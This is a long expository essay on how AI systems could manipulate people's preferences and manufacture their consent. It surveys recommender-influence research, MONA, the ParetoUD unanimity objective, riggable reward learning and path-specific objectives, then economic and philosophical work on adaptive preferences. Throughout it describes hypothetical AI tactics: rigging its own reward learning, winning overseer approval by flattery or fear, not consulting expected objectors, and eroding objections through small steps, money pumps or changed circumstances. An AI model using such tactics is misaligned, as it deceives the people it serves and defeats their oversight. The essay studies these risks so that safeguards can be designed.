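An AI that plans only one or two rounds ahead leaves the natural Bob alone, so designers might try to prevent manipulation by giving AI systems short planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues show that this works for some kinds of influence and backfires for others. For example, clickbait raises a reader's reward at once but makes her disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one round ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later disillusionment and avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

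It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a recommender picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its operators keep retraining it on the results. It chooses only the next video, but its prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

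*MONA* (2025) presents a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it. A theorem in the paper shows that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. That would remove the reason to spend weeks preparing someone to agree, but not the reason to write a single message that wins approval by flattering or frightening the overseer.

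### Whose verdict the AI maximises

Every objective for an AI in this model must specify which version of the person scores each action. For an AI that must obtain consent, that version's preferences are the consulted preferences. Bob's scores over three rounds show how much the choice of version matters.

| Whose verdict counts | Conspiracy content every round | Inaction every round |
|---|---|---|
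| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | -300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | -300 | 30 |
| The conspiracy theorist, whatever happens | 300 | -300 |

Scoring each moment by the current self's preferences rewards an AI for producing selves that give high scores, and it can override a unanimous objection. This objective seems natural because the current self lives through each moment. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow it, since each click reflects what the user wants just then. In another of the paper's examples, a person in his original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three rounds, inaction yields 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore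 influences him, although both selves prefer inaction, because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

Judging outcomes only by the final self's preferences gives an AI even more freedom to change people. The original Bob's -100 no longer counts, so the AI scores higher by changing him even when the horizon is a single round. People who consult the final self hope that it judges with hindsight, but it may also be the self that the AI has influenced longest. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

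Consulting the initial self removes the direct reward for changing someone's mind, because the new opinion does not count. It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps him that way, and turns him back if he recovers. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask to stay a conspiracy theorist.

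A cooking game shows how an AI could lock in preferences that nobody finds objectionable. A player cares about the team's score and likes delivering plates, but she would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot that serves her initial preferences has reason to stop her from picking up an onion, even when using it would raise the score, because she might then spend less time delivering plates.

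An AI that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can also end up changing them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does not pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at -10 per round, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted that. The change in his preferences is a side effect of satisfying his original ones, and the AI gains nothing from it.

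One way to avoid locking people into their current preferences is to serve the preferences they would have developed without the AI. People are then not held to a preference they would have outgrown anyway. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so he still becomes a miserable poet under this objective. The objective also ignores improvements that people would value only after the AI had helped change them, such as a taste for music they would never have acquired alone. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter version, in which the AI serves the person's current preferences but may not alter how those preferences would naturally evolve. In most of their examples, this means the AI can do nothing.

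The remaining option is to name a privileged self and always follow its judgement. Carroll and colleagues show the difficulty with a second case that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores nudges at -100 while tired and at 100 once energised. Many people would side with the natural Bob but with the energised Diana, or would at least hesitate over Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change must give the same answer in both cases, so whoever chooses the privileged self has to rely on something outside the model.

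### Unanimity among one person's possible selves

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids this choice by giving every self a veto. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that the self θ expects, using its own scores throughout. Every cognitive state that the AI could bring about under some policy must therefore find the AI's behaviour at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that leaves no further Pareto improvement among the selves. The full objective is called ParetoUD. It is a unanimity rule in which the voters are the possible versions of one person and the baseline is an AI that does nothing.

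In Bob's case, only inaction passes. His natural self values inaction at 10H and a policy that shows him conspiracy content in m of H rounds at 10H - 110m, so he vetoes any policy with even one round of that content. His conspiracy-theorist self would gain a great deal from the content, but that self's support cannot outweigh the veto. Diana's AI trainer has to stay silent for the same reason.

The vetoes can also block actions that influence nobody. Suppose the AI could book Bob a vaccination, worth 5 to him in his natural state and -100 as a conspiracy theorist. Even if the AI has no intention of turning him into a conspiracy theorist, that self is reachable because the AI could do so, and its veto stops the booking. Adding reachable selves can only reduce the set of policies that pass, so an AI that is better at changing people may be allowed to do less for them.

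This paralysis resembles the deadlock between a fanatic and the heretic he wants punished, except that both objectors are versions of Bob. ParetoUD removes the AI's reason to convert Bob, because his natural self keeps its veto after he has changed. But the system then does nothing, and its designers could get it to act by leaving selves that object out of Θ or by choosing a worse baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful policy passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

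ParetoUD does permit influence when all of a person's selves prefer the result to what would happen without it. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade her to do either. Her future self in each career would prefer that career, but all her selves think that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits both kinds of persuasion and gives no basis for choosing between them, so the AI may decide which of the two she becomes.

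In a more troubling case, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can raise his target to three or four units by making him anxious about dehydration, and he always drinks one unit less than his target. Under ParetoUD, the AI raises the target to three. Charlie then drinks two units, which all his possible selves consider at least as good as one. But he now scores his situation at -5, down from -1 before the AI made him anxious.

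The anxiety does not count against the policy because it is part of the self that judges the policy. The anxious Charlie would be just as anxious when imagining a world in which the AI had done nothing, so the anxiety cancels out when he compares the two. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, although they can score the action that causes it. If Charlie's scores included a strong dislike of being frightened, he could veto the plan. Otherwise, even if every self he could become approves the plan, that approval may still come from fear.

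### Learning processes that an AI can rig

ParetoUD assumes that the AI already knows what every possible self wants. An AI that has to find this out may be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it.

In one example, a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine. The child knows that the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, and so asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask already determined the goal.

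Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the reward function it will produce on average depends on the agent's policy. In symbols, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process assigns to reward function R after that history. The process is unriggable if the average

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the correct reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

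Rigging can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both goals, so that it yields 9 for a banker and 0 for a doctor, while asking the father yields 10 and 1. The child would do better under either goal by asking the father, but still asks the mother because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty in this way.

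In a simulated version on a small grid, the agent chose not to ask either parent which goal to pursue. It could predict that both would say "doctor", but the learning process gave the two goals equal weight until it asked. It went straight for the banker's money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the correct goal, this earned -0.1, while going to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. An AI under a rule that treats silence as consent would have a similar reason not to contact anyone it expected to object.

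An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal so that it will want its own side to lose. The agent will still favour white half the time, so the process is unriggable, but it reverses the goal because losing at chess is easier than winning. Similarly, an AI could leave the overall rate of consent unchanged while shifting people's consent from the plans they would have liked to the plans that are easiest for it to carry out.

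Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an AI that must maximise the reward someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the instructions itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. A unanimity rule could likewise be based on what each person would have said if the AI had never been active, so the AI would have no reason to persuade an objector.

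Nobody can observe this imaginary answer, so the AI must estimate it from a model of the person. The rule also makes it hard for people to correct the AI as they learn more. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

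### Ignoring gains made by changing people

Another approach lets people's preferences change but stops the AI from counting any benefit it gets from the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what they want for it and an AI could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be delicate in this sense.

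Their method uses a diagram of causes and effects. An AI can have an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the chains that pass through the delicate part, Z. The AI scores an action a by the reward it would bring if Z developed as it would have under some default action and everything else responded to a as usual. The action can still change Z, but that change doesn't affect the action's score.

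In a simple test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round yields a reward of 1. The short way yields 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay in the way, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

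If an AI needs people's consent, the method could let it offer payments while removing the benefit of changing their preferences. The effect of a payment would still count, because money can win over an objector without changing his preferences, but the effect of a campaign to make him care less about his valley would not. However, the agent's behaviour at the river suggests a gap in the method. If someone else changes the objector's preferences, or the AI does so by accident, the AI can treat the new consent as part of its situation and act on it. An ally who wanted the project could therefore run the campaign instead of the AI.

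Designers face a harder choice about whether to classify beliefs as delicate. If they do, the AI gains nothing by showing an objector a true survey that would remove a mistaken fear. If they don't, it can gain by using the selective evidence described in the previous section. The diagram separates honest from misleading information only if designers draw a separate path for each, which requires them to know already which information is honest.

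Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked on articles used the service more. In 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations kept exposing users to what they already liked, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

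The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but consider this hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence partly because this simulation showed that side effects can matter. They class the path-specific objective with those based on the person's natural evolution, so an AI pursuing it would still encourage Derek to become a poet.

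These effects are also difficult to estimate. Once an action's consequences extend beyond one step, designers cannot determine from experiments alone how much of the reward came through the delicate part. They also need a simulation or further assumptions about how the person would have changed. Some earlier proposals are special cases of the method. Learning a person's preferences once and freezing them amounts to assuming that those preferences would have stayed the same, and using the counterfactual envelope amounts to assuming that the AI took no action.

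### Deciding which changes should count

To use any of these methods, someone must decide which changes in a person an AI should respect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why appealing to better information settles only some cases. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, an AI can aim at what she would want with full information. If her values drift, or she chooses to change them, her later self need not be better informed or more rational than her earlier one.

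Later work has looked more closely at how preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people who answer the same kind of moral question differently at different times. An AI should follow the later answers if they reflect better-formed views, but perhaps not if people had stopped considering all the information in front of them. Two people could give the same sequence of answers, one for each of these reasons, so a record of answers may not be enough to decide whether to follow the later ones. Diana and Bob presented the same difficulty, and knowing the cause of a change would at least give designers more evidence.

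In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers regulate preference change itself. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values, which can conflict within one person at one time. Under their proposal, an AI should keep the development of these preferences coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and open to the person's approval on reflection. This gives designers more to check than a single score. But some version of the person has to give that approval, and an AI that can change her commitments and values may also change what she approves of when she reflects.

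Most of these models also follow one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) instead studies populations, in which the effects of aligning AI systems depend on how people are connected and how much they differ. These connections matter to a unanimity rule because an AI could change an objector's mind indirectly, by influencing the friends and neighbours whose opinions he tends to adopt. A test that checked only for contact between the AI and the objector would miss this. One could detect the influence by comparing how he developed with how he would have developed if the AI had not acted on him or on them.

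## Adaptive preferences in economics and philosophy

An AI can also obtain consent without communicating with anyone. Suppose it controls the river above the valley and cuts the flow for several years. Carl, who used to fish every evening, misses the river at first and then takes up carpentry. When the AI proposes the reservoir, he can truthfully say he doesn't mind, because he no longer cares about the river. Nobody has argued with him or misled him. This differs from letting his road decay until refusing was worse than signing, because in that case Carl still valued his old life, while here his preferences have changed.

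Whoever designs a form can also influence people's choices by ticking one option in advance. In a 2013 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, patients with terminal illnesses chose between comfort care and treatment to extend life. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 66 per cent when nothing was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that the ticked box had been chosen at random and let them change their answers, but only two of the 132 did. The form may have shaped what the patients wanted, or they may have had no firm view and seen no reason to reopen a painful question.

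### Two meanings of the term

*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls preferences adaptive if people tend to value what they have more than they would if they had something else. The definition covers both a family's growing love of its new house and Carl's loss of interest in the river, and it implies no criticism of either.

Philosophers usually use "adaptive preferences" as Jon Elster did, for preferences that people have fitted to a shortage of options. His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers often treat such preferences as suspect. The fox also fits the economist's definition, but the family in the new house fits only the economist's.

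### Comparing lives when tastes follow them

Economists normally judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares doing this for a policy that also changes those preferences to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table. A person used to A may prefer A to B, but prefer B to A once used to B. He thinks people's preferences for health care systems adapt in this way. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, although he suspects that two of the three countries could do better with another.

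*Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (von Weizsäcker, 2012) cites experiments with coffee mugs as evidence that possession affects preferences. If half of a class of 100 students receive a mug at random, the owners on average demand much more to sell a mug than the others will pay for one.

His formal definition starts with the preferences that a person settles into after living with a basket of goods x for a long time, written ρ(x). Preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y,

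y is better than x under ρ(x) implies y is better than x under ρ(y).

Under this definition of adaptive preferences, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after settling there. This rules out wanting a change, getting used to it, and then wishing to reverse it. Fixed preferences satisfy the definition automatically.

Von Weizsäcker compares baskets A and B by asking what a person would accept step by step. An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which someone used to the current basket always prefers the next one. If such a sequence leads from A to B and none leads back, he regards B as in a sense superior, even if a person at A would refuse to go there directly. He also assumes, in what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes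 will change on the way, provided they don't expect to end up back where they started.

### The two theorems

The comparison would be useless if improvement sequences could return to their starting point, because A would then be superior to itself. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which adaptive preferences prevent this. Small changes in baskets or tastes must not suddenly reverse a ranking, and people must always want more. Indifference curves, which connect baskets that a person likes equally, must also satisfy a regularity condition. With two goods, if two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, those curves must not meet anywhere else. With more than two goods, the theorem also requires that whenever a person can get from x to z by way of y, some blend of x and z also works as the middle step.

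The proof is long, but a simple version works if satisfaction can be compared across different tastes and people get the most from a basket once they are used to it. Each step of an improvement sequence then raises satisfaction, and getting used to the new basket never lowers it. The sequence therefore can't return to its starting point, because the person would have to be more satisfied than before with the same basket and the same tastes.

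Theorem 2 assumes that improvement sequences never circle back. It keeps the assumptions of continuity and of always wanting more, and adds that under constant prices a person ends up buying the same basket whatever tastes he began with. It follows that preferences must be adaptive and that there is a function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. V does not depend on what the person is used to, so economists can use it much like a fixed measure of welfare. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) combines the two results into the claim that improvement sequences never circle back if and only if preferences are adaptive.

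These versions assume that tastes adjust fully after one period. For tastes that change continuously, he needs a further assumption, roughly that they always change in ways that make the current basket more satisfying.

### An example with two goods

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with a person who consumes two goods. Let z be the amount of good 1 divided by the amount of good 2, let p be the price of good 1 relative to good 2, and let w be an average of past values of z that gives recent ones more weight. Demand is

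z = b w^μ p^(-1/γ).

Here b is a basic taste for good 1, μ is the strength of habit (at least 0 and less than 1), and γ, which is above 1, measures how reluctant the person is to substitute one good for the other. If prices stay constant, w approaches z. Setting them equal gives the long-run demand

z = b^(1/(1-μ)) p^(-1/(γ(1-μ))).

If γ = 2, μ = 1/2 and b = 1, and the relative price of good 1 falls from 1 to 1/4, someone who used to consume equal amounts of both goods immediately raises the ratio of good 1 to good 2 to 2. Habit then strengthens the taste for good 1. If tastes catch up with consumption once per period, the ratio rises to 2.8, then 3.4, and approaches 4.

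These values also give a simple rule for consent. The demand function is that of a person who wants to make w/x₁ + 1/x₂ as small as possible, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods. Let the goods be weekly portions of meat and fish. It follows that someone used to m portions of meat and f of fish will agree to switch to m′ and f′ exactly when

m/m′ + f/f′ < 2.

Suppose a person will switch to a new diet only if the ratios of old to new portions, added across meat and fish, total less than 2. Diet A is 4 portions of meat and 1 of fish, and diet B is 2 of meat and 5 of fish. A person used to A refuses B, because 4/2 + 1/5 = 2.2, and a person used to B refuses A, because 2/4 + 5/1 = 5.5. But a person used to A will accept 3 of meat and 2 of fish, because 4/3 + 1/2 is about 1.83. Once used to that, they will accept B, because 3/2 + 2/5 = 1.9.

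The person will never accept a series of changes that leads back to an earlier basket. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every change the person accepts must raise the number of meat portions multiplied by the number of fish portions. This product, which ranks baskets exactly as V does, rises here from 4 to 6 to 10.

### The price of consent in small steps

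The same rule implies that an AI could offer much less compensation by moving slowly. A person accustomed to A would not give up half the meat in one step for any amount of fish, because 4/2 already equals 2. But if the AI cuts the meat by about 1 per cent at a time and lets tastes adapt after each cut, then after 70 steps the person has 2 portions of meat and has received only slightly more than 1 extra portion of fish. With smaller steps, the compensation falls towards exactly 1 portion.

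The first section treated the smallest payment that would win an objector's consent as a fixed number, c. In this example, no payment would win consent to a single large proposal, but about one portion of fish is enough to win consent to seventy small ones. The AI makes no arguments and tells no lies, and the person ends up slightly better off by von Weizsäcker's measure.

Whether this counts as consent depends on what the person votes on. If the AI must disclose the whole plan and the person judges the final outcome by present tastes, the person does not consent. ParetoUD, which gives a veto to every self that the AI could bring about, would also block the plan, because the self that is used to A would veto it. A rule that puts each step to a separate vote would allow the plan.

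### Approval that comes afterwards

Von Weizsäcker thinks that a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate, because most people prefer what they are used to. In his view, "preference entrepreneurs" prevent this by launching projects that a majority would reject beforehand, expecting tastes to follow. He gives Steve Jobs's strategy at Apple as an example. When people later buy the product in large numbers, he takes this as their agreement that the project was a good idea.

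Requiring unanimity would make stagnation worse, because one person attached to the status quo could block any change. An AI bound by this rule, or its designers, might therefore have an incentive to act first and count the approval people give afterward. People can choose whether to buy a new phone, but Carl cannot opt out if the valley is flooded.

Later approval is also weak evidence that a change was an improvement. Theorem 3 in the same paper gives conditions under which approval of an economy-wide project beforehand guarantees approval afterwards. Von Weizsäcker points out that approval afterwards doesn't guarantee approval beforehand. In the meat and fish example, suppose someone forces a person from A to 1 portion of meat and 3 of fish, and then waits. If then offered the chance to return to A, the person refuses, because 1/4 + 3/1 = 3.25. Yet the product has fallen from 4 to 3, so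 the change was a loss by von Weizsäcker's measure.

In his 2014 comment *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg worries that if V identifies what is truly better for people, then someone at A who refuses B is mistaken, and a policy adviser could recommend forcing that person to move to B, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. This is hard to reconcile with von Weizsäcker's view that a free choice is justified simply because it is the person's own. Christoph Vanberg calls this view choice individualism, following Viktor Vanberg, and argues that someone who holds it doesn't need a single correct ranking of A and B, and so doesn't need preferences to be adaptive.

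Vanberg also questions the Improvement Axiom. It seems plausible for learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for drinking and smoking, where people may want a little more at each stage and still not want the habit. The axiom compares whole paths, while the rest of the theory compares baskets at single moments. Vanberg reads von Weizsäcker as tacitly assuming that if someone prefers a path, its end must be better than its beginning.

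These objections seem right, but choice individualism offers little protection against the seventy small steps, because it requires us to respect the person's consent to each step as well as their refusal of the large change.

Von Weizsäcker suggests a test for illegitimate influence. People can settle on a basket that is better than any basket close to it but worse, by V, than another they could afford. He thinks advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps them there when they would otherwise have settled on the better one, and that cigarette advertising might fail this test. He rejects the simpler rule that people's true tastes are the ones they had before the advertising. He asks why a taste created by an advertisement shouldn't count if a taste created by a new product does.

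### When someone else shapes the tastes

The 2013 theory assumes that a person's tastes respond only to their own past consumption, and in a fixed way. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), von Weizsäcker still argues that economists can allow for changing preferences and base their judgements on what individuals want. But V can guide those judgements only if the AI cannot alter how tastes respond.

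Von Weizsäcker illustrates the danger with a man who has "anti-adaptive" preferences, which means he values things less when he has them. The man sells his piano for €500, finds that he now values a piano at more than €700, and buys a similar one for €700. He agreed to both trades, but he ends up with a similar piano and €200 less. Von Weizsäcker argues that people like this would lose so much to exploiters that learning and natural selection should have made the trait rare. His argument may hold for exploiters who have to work with existing tastes, but selection would offer much less protection against an AI that could create the tastes it needed.

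Exploitation is possible even with adaptive preferences if there are only a few options. Von Weizsäcker's example has three baskets, which could also be three plans for the valley: a nature reserve (A), a campsite (B) and a reservoir (C).

| Plan that residents are used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nature reserve | B | A | C |
| B, campsite | C | B | A |
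| C, reservoir | A | C | B |

Each row is a consistent ranking. The preferences are adaptive, because people at A who want B still prefer B to A once they are used to B, and the same is true of the other two steps. Yet the residents agree unanimously to go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If the AI charges each of them 1 per change, and each change is worth more than that to them at the time, then after three unanimous votes they are back with the nature reserve they started with and each is 3 poorer. Theorem 1 doesn't exclude this case, because it assumes goods whose amounts can vary gradually.

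Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, and pays a small sum to end up back at the start. Gustafsson uses this case to argue that such preferences are irrational. The valley's residents rank the three plans consistently at every moment, so they are not irrational in this way. Their preferences conflict only across time, and an AI that can shape tastes freely can create that conflict itself.

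Such an AI could also do something worse than charge fees. Suppose someone has 4 portions of meat and 4 of fish. If the AI gives this person a strong enough taste for meat, they will prefer 5 portions of meat and 1 of fish. If it then gives them a taste for fish, they will prefer 1 portion of meat and 2 of fish to what they now have. After these two voluntary exchanges, the person has less meat and less fish than they started with.

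A rule that checks each vote separately would miss all of this. One remedy is to compare the final result with the original position, using people's original preferences. This would block paying 3 to stay at A and swapping 4 and 4 for 1 and 2, because nobody would have agreed to either at the outset. But it would also block the two-step move from 4 portions of meat and 1 of fish to 2 and 5, and many people are glad to have acquired tastes they would once have refused. A looser check could block a result only if people preferred the original position under every set of tastes they held along the way. It would stop the fees and the loss of both goods while permitting acquired tastes. But it would also permit the forced move to 1 portion of meat and 3 of fish, because the adapted person approves of it.

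### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster raised the philosophical problem in the early 1980s as a challenge to utilitarianism. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, fencing off the grapes does the fox no harm, because he doesn't want them. Elster answered that the fox doesn't want them because he cannot get them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. A unanimity rule has the same weakness, because the fox would not object to the fence.

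In the fable, the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes he knew were sweet, he would have no false belief to correct, and better information might never make him object again to going without them. His consent would pass the earlier section's tests for conflicting or mistaken beliefs.

Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately change what they want, which he called character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may decide to want less and work at it for years. The fox's desires change through a process that he neither chooses nor notices. Elster also thought that the fox tends to belittle what he cannot have, while a planner is more likely to learn to value what he can have. Carl's case does not fit this contrast neatly, because the AI planned the change in his desires and Carl, like the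 fox, did not notice it.

Elster suggested checking whether a person is free to choose otherwise. If so, necessity cannot have shaped the preference. For Carl, this means restoring the river and asking him again. If he goes back to fishing, his indifference was probably sour grapes. If he stays with carpentry, the answer is less clear, because a habit can outlast the shortage that started it. In the meat and fish example, a person who has adapted to a loss refuses to go back to the old basket even when it is on offer.

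A preference can't be suspect merely because no one chose it. Few people choose their first language, or the food and landscape they grow up to love, and a voting rule that disqualified all such preferences would leave very little to count. Some philosophers therefore object to the process being hidden, and treat a preference as suspect if the person could no longer regard it as their own if they knew how it arose.

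### Deprived people who do not complain

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, was concerned with people who have had few options all their lives. Those with little hope of change may learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible. A measure based on satisfaction will then make their situation look much better than it is. One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows, but Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

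The figures cannot show whether the widows felt well or had learned not to complain. A rule that treats silence as consent would count them as consenting in either case, because they would not have objected.

Martha Nussbaum gives examples from her work in India. One woman had carried bricks at a kiln for years, for less pay than the men received, and did not think she was being wronged. Malnourished women without clean water in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. An AI seeking unanimous consent would have found these women easy to satisfy before the programme and harder to satisfy afterwards, so it would have had a reason to keep the programme away from them.

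Sen and Nussbaum conclude that policy should aim at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health or taking part in politics. Nussbaum lists the central ones, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. By this standard, they can condemn an AI for making deprived people content even if they don't know how it did so.

The capability standard requires a view of what people need that does not depend on whether they want it. Subjectivists will ask whose attitudes support that view, and they can at least look for an answer in the public discussion Sen appeals to. The standard is also less useful for someone like Carl, who has lost interest in a river. The AI removed his objection on purpose, but he is healthy and housed and can vote, so he may still be well above any reasonable threshold.

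### In defence of adapted people

In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many preferences that others had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, a violinist who injures her hand may come to love teaching. Her new preference is a response to what she can no longer do, but it would be strange to tell her to ignore it. Bruckner distinguishes worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal of them. On this view, Carl's consent counts if he reflects on his new indifference to the river and approves of it. This approach respects Carl and requires no list of needs. But his appraisal can adapt along with his tastes, and an AI that had years to make him indifferent may also have made him glad about it.

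Serene Khader, who writes about development programmes for women, objects to treating deprived people as unable to judge their own lives. A woman who eats last and least does not necessarily believe she deserves less. She may be doing it to stay on good terms with relatives whose support she needs, and might stop as soon as she had a better option. An outsider who concludes that deprivation has impaired her ability to choose has misunderstood her, and may take away the arrangement she depends on.

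Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Even then, she sees a reason to work with the person to change the conditions rather than override the preference. Her account needs only a modest standard of flourishing, which people from different cultures could agree on through discussion.

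Khader's distinction between a bargain and a changed desire matters for voting. A secret ballot with protection against reprisals might reveal the objection of a woman who is only keeping the peace, but it would not help someone who has stopped minding.

### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose Carl still has a veto over the reservoir and, now that he is content, doesn't use it. If all that matters is what he prefers today, the reservoir can go ahead. Choice individualism leads to almost the same answer. Under it, we can condemn the AI for cutting off the river if Carl had a right to the water, but if the river belonged to the AI's owner, we have no grounds to object to the contentment that followed.

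Von Weizsäcker's measure can classify more than this as harmful without a standard of welfare from outside Carl's own choices. By this measure, he would be worse off if no series of changes that he would have accepted leads from a full river to carpentry beside a dry one. The judgment would then depend less on his actual silence than on decisions he never faced. Somebody would have to estimate those decisions from a model of how his tastes change, and the estimate would be useless if the AI had altered that process too.

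In Elster's account, the problem is how Carl became indifferent, so his failure to object would carry little weight until the AI had restored the river and given him time to get used to it again. No one has to decide whether fishing is better than carpentry. The account still relies on the value of autonomy, which someone who cared only about satisfied wants would have no reason to accept. Bruckner's approach also avoids an independent standard, but under it the veto lapses if Carl endorses the change in himself. For Sen and Nussbaum, whether he uses the veto is only limited evidence of how he is doing, and they would look at what he can now do. Under Khader's approach, the first step would be to ask him what he gave up and why.

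A simpler safeguard would be to record Carl's objection before the AI alters the river, and to keep it in force until he withdraws it once the river is running again. A subjectivist could accept this, despite the usual drawback of fixing preferences in advance, because it relies only on Carl's own attitudes. But it would not protect his grandchildren, who have never seen the river full and have no earlier objection to record. Elster could still question their consent because the dry river limited what they could learn to want, and Sen and Nussbaum could question it if the loss of the river left the grandchildren unable to do something important.

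## Whether subjectivism can separate persuasion from manipulation

Most people would object if an AI dried up Carl's river to end his opposition to the reservoir, but few would object if it showed him an accurate survey. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that only the first act wrongs Carl. Subjectivists need another explanation, and some critics think they cannot give one. These critics argue that if values are only attitudes, every attempt to change someone's values is just an attempt to replace that person's attitudes with one's own. A subjectivist who defended a unanimity rule would then have no grounds for rejecting manufactured consent.

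### Changing beliefs and changing attitudes

The charge began as an objection to emotivism, the theory that people use moral language mainly to express attitudes and to influence the attitudes of others. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson compared describing attitudes to describing a desert, and making moral judgements to irrigating it. On his account, when Ana tells Carl that the reservoir would be good, she means something like "I approve of this; do so as well". He thought this translation was too blunt, because nobody can approve of something on command. He held that moral words work by suggestion, often without the hearer fully noticing.

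In one of his examples, a mother tells her children that they all like to be neat. She doesn't believe it, but hopes that saying so will make it true. An AI could use the same method in the valley by telling each resident that everybody welcomes the reservoir.

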